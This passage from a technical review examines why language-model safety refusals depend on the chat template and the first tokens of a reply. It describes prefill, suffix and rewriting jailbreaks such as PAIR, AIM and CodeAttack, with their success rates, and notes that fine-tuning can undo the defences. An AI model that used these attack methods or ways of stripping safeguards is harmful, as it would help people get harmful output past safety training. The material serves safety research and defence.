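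The rise in the middle layers suggests that the early layers respond to the disguise and that later layers can still recover what the request is about. The low signal in successful attacks is harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues found that states at the last template token group by whether the model will refuse. A probe there could classify a harmful request as harmless just because the model is about to comply. Running the same probes at the last instruction token, where states group by harmfulness, would show whether successful attacks hide the harm or only prevent the refusal.

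The failed and successful attacks may also be of different types. In the study's main test, one hand-written attack never worked on this model, while attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrote the request worked 56.6% of the time. If the attacks in the probe experiment followed a similar pattern, the difference between the two groups' curves partly reflects the type of attack.

Leong and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an intervention. Altering the template-region states alone raised compliance in the models they tested, which were open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The layer-by-layer probe covers only one of these models, and the researchers say that other safety-trained models need not share the weakness. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on a closed model such as Claude, because its public interface doesn't expose internal states. There is behavioural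 evidence about bad starts in frontier models, but these studies don't show whether those models' safety depends on the template.

### Does the template cause the weakness?

Leong and colleagues argue that models rely on the template region as a shortcut, which makes them vulnerable. This explanation is plausible for attacks that change the wording of a request. If refusal depends on a summary at a few tokens, an attack needs only to disrupt that summary and can leave the harmful words in the user's message.

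The explanation doesn't work as well for prefills. Attention runs only backward, so the reply can't change the states at positions 1 to 27. In a prefilled run, the template region therefore contains the same signals as in a run where the model refuses. The model complies even though every later token can attend to those signals, because the prefill skips the one prediction that normally turns them into a refusal.

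Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness can also be detected partway through a reply. They inserted a fresh assistant header there and trained linear probes on the model's states at the header. The probes separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy and did better than probes on the last token the model had written. The harmful replies came from one misaligned model and the harmless ones from other datasets, so differences in style may have raised the accuracy. Still, the fresh header often made the models refuse, an effect some defences rely on, and this is hard to explain if the states contained no information about harmfulness.

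Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of refusals at a fresh header to training, in which refusals repeatedly follow the assistant header, rather than to the template itself. On this account, both kinds of shallowness have the same origin. When refusals appear in training only at the start of a reply, the model learns to prepare them at the tokens just before it and does not learn to refuse anywhere else.

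Qi and colleagues describe how ordinary training would produce this gap. The example replies that people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always begin with a refusal, the training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason why even the refusals themselves teach mainly their first words. When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to that token's score is

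$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

where $z$ is the score before the softmax. At $p = 0.02$ the gradient is −0.98, and at $p = 0.95$ it is only −0.05. A base model doesn't expect a refusal, but once one has begun it can predict much of the rest, so the later words give it less to learn.

Their theorem assumes that $p$ approaches 1. In the base models they measured, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to about 0.5, which leaves a gradient of −0.5. The argument therefore explains why training changes the opening predictions more than later ones, but not why it would leave the later ones almost unchanged. The missing examples that Qi and colleagues point to probably matter more for prefills, because more training on finishing refusals would not teach a model to break off a harmful answer.

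Lyu and colleagues also show that safety can fail after the start of a reply. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens and then inserted a short piece of a harmful answer. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat further trained on ordinary refusals, 25 harmful tokens led to harmful replies in 76.6% of cases, compared with 75.3% when the same amount of harmful text came at the beginning, so starting with a refusal gave almost no protection. The model seems to continue whatever the latest text has begun, a tendency that pretraining rewards and that doesn't depend on the template.

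The comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right. Moving text from the user's message to the reply puts it after the template region, but it also gives the model a bad opening to continue from, so either change could cause the jump in unsafe replies. They argue mathematically that recent tokens receive nearly all the attention, so the added text dominates when it comes last. But they assume this attention pattern without proving it, and they treat the template states as irrelevant, although Leong and colleagues found signals there that drive refusal.

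Some newer evidence suggests that training determines where safety concentrates. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then a decision token before its response. The token-by-token divergence between that model and one without safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades, so the usual concentration in the first few tokens is not inevitable. However, this measurement covers only the model's outputs, and the decision may still depend on a signal in the template region.

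### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A controlled test would fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same refusals. Some copies would train on replies that open with the refusal, and others on replies where the refusal begins at a random point. Within each group, some copies would train with a fixed template and others with a template whose tokens kept changing. If reliance on the template causes the weakness, varying the template should reduce the damage from a bad start to the reply, even when every training refusal comes first. If the position of the refusals is the cause, varying the template should make little difference, while moving the refusals should help with either kind of template.

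*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) shows how such a comparison could be made. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that precedes the safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The methods produced different internal mechanisms. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose gradually across the layers after training on reasoning, but peaked in the middle-to-late layers after the other two methods.

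Training on reasoning also moves the refusal away from the start of the reply, so the experiment provides some of the variation needed. But Nguyen and colleagues compared layers and components rather than template positions, and their safety tests changed the prompt without prefilling the reply. The training data weren't fully matched, since preference optimisation used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Like nearly all of these studies, theirs measured refusal, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that finding refusal in a few components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

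Researchers could also test existing open models, without any training, by using prefilled replies that still end in a refusal. They could replace the template-region states with states from a harmless request, but only after the prefill, when the model starts writing its own tokens. If the refusals disappeared, the model was still using the template's signal well into the reply. If the refusals remained, the model must have drawn on the user's words or on the harmful text already in the reply.

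## Can safety be made independent of the template?

If a model refuses mainly at the assistant header, developers can teach it to refuse from anywhere in the reply. Qi and colleagues, Leong and colleagues and *HARC* do this by extending the refusal signal into the reply. Zhang and colleagues instead keep bringing the model back to the header by inserting it again as the model writes.

A model that refused everything would stop every attack, so each result also needs a figure for how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Only some of the studies give one.

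### Training on replies that turn back

Ordinary training data contain no answers that begin harmfully and then stop, so Qi and colleagues made some. Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the answer off after $k$ tokens, often in mid-sentence, and put the refusal straight after it. The model then trains on this loss:

$$L = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

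The first term trains the model to produce the refusal after the partial answer. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions $x'$, with its own earlier answers $y'$ as targets, so that its behaviour on them stays the same. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. They applied this recovery training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat because Meta has not published its safety training pipeline.

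| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The prefills were at most 40 tokens long, well within the range covered in training. The suffix attack is a harder test of generalisation because nothing like it appeared in the training examples. It appends a string of tokens, optimised to make a compliant opening likely, and it still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests.

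Qi and colleagues measured the effect on helpfulness by comparing the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on a general benchmark. The model's win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this doesn't measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues later tested recovery training further into a harmful answer. After 500 tokens of such an answer, ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four benchmarks, while a version trained to recover within about the first hundred tokens refused in 47% to 61%. They conclude that the training only pushes the point of failure deeper. But the trained model often recovered well beyond the depths it was trained on, so it had learned more than to recover at a fixed depth.

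Recovery training was less effective against attacks that reword the request. Averaged over four attacks, the success rate fell from 47% to 12% in Llama 2, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% in Gemma. Most of Gemma's improvement was against the suffix attack, and its average for the three rewording attacks fell only from 83% to 77%. The recovery examples pair openly harmful requests with openly harmful answers, which may be why they help so little when the request is disguised.

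The effect was also fragile. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found their recovery-trained Llama 2 more durable than the original under harmless fine-tuning.

The evidence on whether recovery training increases wrong refusals is mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that it increases them substantially, and they report such a rise for Llama 2 but not for Gemma. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts containing alarming words, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% and the original 14.0%.

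*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with wrong refusals in the training data. Following the earlier RECAP method, it starts half of its training examples with misleading reasoning. Harmful prompts come with reasoning from a weakly aligned model, and harmless prompts with reasoning from an overcautious one, so the model practises overriding both kinds of mistake. But the evaluation generates its prefills the same way, so it doesn't test whether the model would recover from other kinds of bad reasoning.

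Researchers can also strengthen safety at later tokens without training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, ran a base model alongside its chat version and penalised every token that the base model scored higher than the chat model did. If the base model gives a token a score of 5 and the chat model gives it 3, a full-strength penalty lowers the chat model's score to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of four-token prefill attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%.

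The penalty pushed the chat model far from the base model, raising their divergence late in the reply from about 0.5 to 6. Bach and colleagues found little loss on most of their benchmarks, but these mainly involve multiple-choice or very short answers, so they would not reveal damage to longer text. They also don't measure whether the model wrongly refuses requests.

### A probe that watches the reply

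Without changing the weights, Leong and colleagues applied probes to the first 50 tokens of replies. They had built these probes at template positions to separate harmful from harmless requests. The harmful replies came from successful attacks. Probes from the middle layers still classified the replies fairly accurately.

This result helps settle whether those probes detect harm or only a coming refusal. The model was complying in both groups of replies, so an intention to refuse could not have separated them. The direction must also carry information about the content, although this information could be the topic of the text rather than a judgment that it is harmful.

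The defence uses the same direction twice, to detect harmful text and to stop it. At each reply position $i$, in one chosen layer, it applies this rule:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + \alpha d & \text{if } x_i \cdot d > \lambda \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ points from harmless to harmful, $\lambda$ is the alarm threshold and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose $d = (2, 0)$, $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$. A state of $(3, 1)$ scores 6, so the rule moves it to $(5, 1)$. A state of $(2, 1)$ scores 4 and stays unchanged.

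For Llama-3-8B, the best direction came from layer 13 at the template's final line break, position 27 in the numbered prompt. The rule is meant to restore the harmfulness signal that fades at the start of a reply when an attack succeeds. Leong and colleagues set the threshold midway between the average scores of harmful and harmless replies to suit the states found there.

| Model | Attack | Success without the rule | Success with the rule |
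|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

AIM is a fixed, hand-written role-play prompt, AmpleGCG generates suffixes, and PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Leong and colleagues used replies from PAIR and AmpleGCG attacks to choose the layer and position, which may have favoured the method in the results for those two attacks. They did not use AIM to make this choice, yet AIM's success rate in Gemma still fell to zero.

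The experiment tests only attacks, so how often the method wrongly refuses harmless requests is unknown. The rate could be considerable, because the rule checks every token and one false alarm may be enough to disrupt an answer. If the probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently each time, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm. Real errors would cluster, which would lower the figure. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the model still relies on the template.

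### Inserting the header again

Zhang and colleagues make more use of the template. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, pauses the reply at regular intervals and appends a fresh assistant header to a temporary copy of the conversation. One version lets the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If a refusal appears, the software returns it and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues. The other version generates no text and instead applies a linear probe to the internal state at one token of the new header.

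The probe was trained on replies of up to 500 tokens, with a reading every 25 tokens. It was more than 99.5% accurate, better than a probe on the last written token, even though both positions have access to the same text.

The gap exists partly because the last written token could be anything, so the probe has to detect harm among many unrelated differences, while the header token is the same at every check. Zhang and colleagues also say that refusal training concentrates evidence of harm at the header.

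Their comparison of tokens suggests that consistency alone isn't enough. A line break is just as constant as the header tokens, but it gave a much weaker signal. The role name was often the best choice, sometimes better than the header's final token, so the probe reads "assistant" in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and "model" in Gemma. Even without the markers around it, "assistant" worked far better than a line break.

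The signal at the header also becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. Zhang and colleagues plotted the states of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless cases overlapped just after the prompt. Further into the reply, they separated at inserted headers but became more mixed at the last written token. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a separation, so the probe's accuracy is better evidence than the plot.

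After 500 tokens of harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases when it continued from a new header, depending on the benchmark. The probe caught at least 99.7%. It had an advantage in this test because its harmful training examples came from the same misaligned model as the prefills. Attacks through the prompt remove that advantage because the tested model writes the harmful reply itself. The table gives average success rates for four such attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

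| Model | No defence | New header, model continues | New header, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe version needs access to internal states, so Zhang and colleagues could test only the other version on Claude Sonnet 4. They approximated a new header by adding a second assistant message that contained only the word "assistant". Refusal rates returned to at least 90% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't show the final token sequence, so it is hard to tell whether a header or the unusual interruption caused the refusals.

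Wrong refusals were rare. On Gemma, the probe flagged 0.4% of the XSTest prompts and at most 1.8% of the prompts on any of seven ordinary benchmarks. The check that lets the model continue flagged 6.2% on XSTest. These figures exclude the 14.0% of prompts that Gemma refuses by itself.

The probe was less robust to fine-tuning than its results on prefills suggest. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills in Gemma. But after only 100 steps, the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that generates readable adversarial prompts, rose from 2% to 34%. Some of this increase may not reflect harmful replies, because Zhang and colleagues count any reply the probe doesn't flag as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless.

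### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

*HARC* builds on the finding that harmfulness is represented at the last instruction token and refusal in the template region. It adds a second pair of directions, computed from the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The researchers obtained harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction. In this second pair, the harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies.

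Successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B differed in how they scored before the reply began. Prompts that give the model an uninhibited persona still registered as harmful but scored low on refusal. PAIR's rewritten requests scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, scored low on both. Once the model was writing its reply, both scores were high for the persona and PAIR attacks and lower for CodeAttack.

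The researchers interpret this as recognition of harm that comes too late to change the response. The harmfulness readings fit that account, but the refusal readings are odd because these attacks succeeded. Evidently, a state can lie far along this "refusal" direction while the model complies. The plot also shows each type of attack at the token where its signal peaks, which makes a late recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

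The fine-tuning method tries to make both signals strong whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same for refusal at a template token. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

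$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. A harmful prompt with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, most of it from the weak refusal signal. Matching terms apply to the reply. Further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless text close to the original.

*HARC* calls this coupling, although no term links the two similarities. Training pushes each toward its own target, and they rise together only because it does so on the same prompts. An attack that hides harm in an unfamiliar way could still separate them.

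<br>

| Model | Average harm score, before and after | XSTest refusals, before and after | CoCoNot refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430, 0.092 | 10.9%, 3.5% | 7.4%, 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632, 0.133 | 9.1%, 2.6% | 9.4%, 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618, 0.064 | 4.8%, 6.5% | 2.0%, 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523, 0.148 | 0.4%, 3.5% | 2.7%, 14.8% |

For the two smaller models, *HARC* reports these results as 4.67-fold and 4.75-fold falls in attack success. It measures attack success by having GPT-4o grade each reply from 1 to 5, then averaging the grades and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful, or that every reply gave vague general information. The falls are large on either reading, but they are falls in the average grade rather than in the share of attacks that worked.

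Wrong refusals stayed level or fell in the smaller models, except that Llama's rose slightly on CoCoNot, a second test of needless refusals. The larger models did worse. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 14.8% of the harmless CoCoNot prompts after training, up from 2.7%. That increase is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of over-refusal as close to the baseline.

It is also unclear how much the reply terms contribute. On three attacks, training only on the prompt positions gave Llama the same average harm score as the full method (0.120) and gave Qwen a lower one (0.147 against 0.173). The full method's advantage was fewer wrong refusals (3.5% against 3.9% in Llama). All the attacks worked through the prompt. The researchers didn't test a prefill, which would show directly whether a reply signal can stop an answer that has already gone wrong.

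Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the method's effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that the small size of the change, which helps preserve the model's other abilities, also makes it easy to reverse.

### Less template or more

Any-Depth Alignment exploits the model's dependence on the template rather than reducing it, by giving the model another chance to refuse at the point in the template where it learned to refuse. The version that lets the model continue generating therefore works best in models whose ordinary refusals are strong, such as Llama 2, and works poorly in Ministral. The operator also has to keep the checks running, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

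Recovery training and *HARC* change the model, so they still apply when someone else runs it. Recovery training comes closest to making safety independent of the template, because its refusals begin partway through a reply with no header before them. *HARC* is only partly independent, because it strengthens refusal in the template region as well as in the reply. The rule from Leong and colleagues acts throughout the reply but uses a direction learned at the template.

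A model trained to recover from harmful prefills may still rely on the template even if attacks succeed less often. It may only have learned to use information about harmfulness from the template tokens later in its response. Patching the activations at those tokens after a prefill would show whether the model still relies on them.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The Ministral results suggest that a model can have information about harm and fail to use it. A linear probe at a new header caught 98% of the attacks, but Ministral failed to refuse 60% of them when continuing from the same header. In this case, at least, the model's use of the information was shallow.

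The model may not have been keeping track of the harm as it wrote. The header can attend to the whole reply, so the network may recognise the text as harmful only when the new token arrives. Recognising harm in text that is already written isn't very hard. IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate classifier that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, caught every attack on Ministral. Probes on ordinary reply tokens are better evidence of tracking, and those from Leong and colleagues worked without a new header.

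A model can fail to recognize that a disguised request is harmful. At the last instruction token of Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's rewrites produced a weaker harmfulness signal than ordinary harmless prompts did, so the model had no sign of harm to act on at that point. The signal appeared only once the reply had made the content explicit. With CodeAttack it stayed weak even then, and *HARC* lowered that attack's harm score in Llama only from 0.350 to 0.290.

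## Do sparse autoencoders trained on a base model work on its chat version?

Each probe in these defences detects one concept that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find tens of thousands of features without anyone naming them first, but it takes far more computing power to train. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations.

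Developers can fine-tune a base model many times, and few of the resulting models would get sparse autoencoders (SAEs) if each needed its own set. Reusing the base model's SAEs would avoid training new ones. The chat model's activations have the right dimensions for these SAEs, but that doesn't guarantee a useful output.

### Putting the reconstruction into the model

To test an SAE, researchers run the chat model up to the layer the SAE was trained on, replace the residual stream there with the SAE's reconstruction, and then run the remaining layers. If the reconstruction lacks something that later layers use, the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

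The size of the damage depends on three values of the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the correct next tokens. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when researchers set the layer's output to zero. From these they calculate the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

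A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is as bad as erasing the layer scores 0%.

The other common measure ignores the model's predictions and compares the vectors directly. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. Suppose two activations are just the numbers 2 and 6, and the SAE returns 3 and 6. The average squared error is 0.5 and the variance is 4, so the FVU is 0.125. Explained variance is one minus this, or 87.5%. It turns negative when the SAE does worse than always returning the average.

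### The result for Mistral-7B

In 2024, researchers applied this test to the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 1 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the residual stream at the same middle layer. The training text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the main test used the same kind of text without any chat template. They also left out a small number of tokens with unusually large activations.

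The table gives the results for the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct at layer 16.

| What the later layers receive | Loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.70 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Reconstruction, chat model's SAE | 1.78 | 99.0% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Reconstruction, base model's SAE | 1.80 | 98.8% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Zeros | 10.37 | 0% | – | – |

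For the base model's SAE, the loss recovered is (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 8.57 / 8.67, which is about 98.8%.

That figure makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the layer is a very weak baseline. With the layer zeroed, Mistral-7B does no better than picking tokens at random from its vocabulary of 32,000, which would give a loss of 10.37 (the natural logarithm of 32,000). An SAE that raised the loss to 2.57 would still recover 90%. The researchers themselves called this baseline very unrealistic.

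The plain increase in loss is more informative. The base model's SAE adds 0.10 to the loss, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%. The chat model's own SAE adds 0.08, which lowers it by about 8%. Most of the increase therefore comes from using an SAE at all, and only 0.02 comes from training it on the base model instead of the chat model.

Transfer from the chat model to the base model was worse. The chat model's SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28, while the base model's own SAE raised it by 0.12.

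### Why explained variance looks worse

The two SAEs differ more in explained variance. The base model's SAE leaves 39.1% of the variance in the chat model unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat model's SAE, so its squared error is just over a quarter higher. The base model's SAE also uses more features, which normally helps reconstruction, so the gap might have been larger at equal sparsity.

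A reconstruction error of a given size lowers explained variance equally in every direction, but it affects the loss only if later layers turn it into a different prediction. Suppose chat training added a component to the residual stream that makes replies more polite. On an encyclopedia article, this component might not change any predictions. An SAE trained on the base model would have no feature for it and would leave it out of the reconstruction, which would lower explained variance without raising the loss.

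Lieberum and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the same pattern in Gemma 2. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate, and also adds some chat-specific features that have less influence on the next token. The measurements fit this explanation, but they would also fit small changes to many existing features.

In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two measures ranked the SAEs differently. The base model's SAE explained less of the variance in the chat model than the chat model's own SAE did (59.2% against 76.1%), but it also raised the loss by less (0.24 against 0.43).

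### Tokens with very large activations

The researchers left out about 0.2% of the tokens in the text, and the SAEs failed badly on these when moved between models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 53% of the excluded tokens were start-of-text tokens and 46% were line breaks. Including them raised the average squared error of the base model's SAE from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowered its explained variance to 32.2%, but the loss rose only from 1.80 to 1.84. In the Qwen chat model, the loss rose more, from 3.23 to 3.69.

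The researchers fixed most of this by training the base model's SAEs a little further on the chat model's activations. For Mistral, this took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train an SAE from scratch. With the large activations included, the adapted SAE gave a loss of 1.81 and explained 65.4% of the variance, nearly matching the chat model's own SAE while using fewer active features. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens were enough to get a slightly better loss than the chat model's own SAE. The extra training again used text from the Pile, so it adapted the SAEs to the chat model but not to conversations. The researchers also did not check whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret.

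Many published SAEs exclude such tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) leave out start, end and padding tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a filter that removes any activation with an extremely large norm (the length of the vector).

Skipping the start-of-text token loses little, since it can't attend to the request. Skipping line breaks matters more for anyone studying chat templates, because in Llama 3 the model picks the first word of its reply at a double line break, in position 27. A filter based on activation size could remove such a position from the training data if its activations were large, and the average scores wouldn't show the omission.

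### Models that changed too much

In Gemma 1 2B, the base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12 even without large activations, so they do not explain the failure. The chat model's own SAE raised the loss only to 3.19. The base model's SAE had an explained variance of −1,499%, which means that its squared error was about 16 times the variance. The likely cause is the fine-tuning, because this chat model's weights differ unusually far from its base model's.

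The researchers also applied base-model SAEs to two models fine-tuned for specific subjects, one from each of these families. MetaMath is a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics. The other is a version of Gemma 1 2B trained on Python code, which started from the chat model and so had gone through two rounds of fine-tuning.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
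| Cosine similarity of fine-tuned and base activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Loss added by the SAE in the base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss added by the SAE in the fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance in the fine-tuned model | 58% | −1,027% |
| Correlation of feature activations, base and fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The cosine similarity in the first row is easy to compute and needs no SAE, so it could serve as a quick check before reusing one. Two models are too few to tell how similar the activations have to be for reuse to work.

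The last row compares how strongly individual features activate on the same text in the base and fine-tuned models, which is closer to what SAE users care about. The researchers correlated the two sets of activations for each of about 1,000 sampled features. Most of Mistral's features activated on the same tokens in both models. In Gemma the average correlation was low, but about a tenth of the features had correlations above 0.8. Some of Gemma's features may therefore have survived fine-tuning, even though the SAE as a whole was useless on the fine-tuned model.

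This comparison used general text, like the SAEs' training data. Features for algebra or Python may have changed more on text about the subjects covered in fine-tuning.

### Reconstructing conversations

The main Mistral test also left out conversations, where the SAEs did worse. The researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 50 instructions from Alpaca and measured the loss on its own replies. Without an SAE, the loss was 0.16, which means the model typically gave about 85% probability to the token it had chosen. This fell to 63% with the chat model's SAE in place and 61% with the base model's. Loss recovered was still above 97% for both.

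The damage is similar because both SAEs were trained on the same general text, so comparing them isn't a fair test of how much better an SAE made for chat could be.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using web documents wrapped in Gemma's chat template. They left out the markers that open the user's turn, since those are the same in every document and have much larger activations. They then compared these SAEs with the base model's on 1,024 replies from the chat model.

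Both sets of SAEs increased the loss only a little, the base model's slightly more than the chat model's. The gap in unexplained variance was wider, as it was in Mistral. Rescaling the chat model's activations to match the average size of the base model's did not help, so the difference isn't only in overall scale. But the training data for the chat model's SAEs still included no real conversations.

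Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to use Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs to study refusals in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, and first checked whether that was reasonable. They continued training the SAEs for five middle layers on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how much each version of the SAEs added to the chat model's loss on its replies to Alpaca instructions, which was 0.299 without an SAE.

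| Layer | Loss added by the base model's SAE | Loss added after training on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| 13 | 0.165 | 0.036 |
| 14 | 0.179 | 0.029 |
| 15 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 0.128 | 0.028 |

The base model's SAEs did about four to seven times as much damage as the versions given extra training. The difference looks trivial when the same results are expressed as loss recovered, with 98% to 99% for the base model's SAEs and 100% for the others. Yeo and colleagues thought it unimportant for their purpose because they selected features on prompts, where the two versions had similar losses. It is more of a concern for anyone using a base model's SAE to study replies. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the chat model's activations or from the conversational text, because the extra training changed both at once.

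They also measured how well each version reproduced the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed directions was 0.86 for the base model's SAE and 0.98 after training on conversations. Squaring these values shows that about 26% of the base SAE's reconstruction, by squared length, did not lie along the original direction, compared with 4% for the adapted version. Yeo and colleagues describe the adapted version as slightly more faithful, which seems an understatement. The base model's SAE still captures most of the refusal direction, but it reconstructs it noticeably less accurately than its average loss suggests.

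Loss is an unreliable measure of how well an SAE works on user messages. On harmful prompts in the chat template, the base model's SAE at layer 15 lowered the loss from 5.65 to 5.37, for a loss recovered of 110%. Lieberum and colleagues also saw the loss fall on user messages in some cases. They point out that chat training does not reward a model for predicting what users write, so the model may get worse at it.

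A base model, by contrast, learned to predict all kinds of text. The base model's SAE may discard something that chat training added, which would move the chat model's predictions back toward the base model's. If so, a score above 100% is a sign of missing information.

### The deepest layers

Nearly all of these tests used layers far from the end of the network. Fine-tuning should matter more near the end, because each layer's activations depend on all earlier layers, so small weight changes can add up. The last layers also finish choosing the next token, which is what the training acts on.

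*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model were each inserted into the instruction-tuned model at six depths. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two changed the loss by almost the same amount. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE did much more damage. The pattern was the same on ordinary text and on 30-token replies to instructions.

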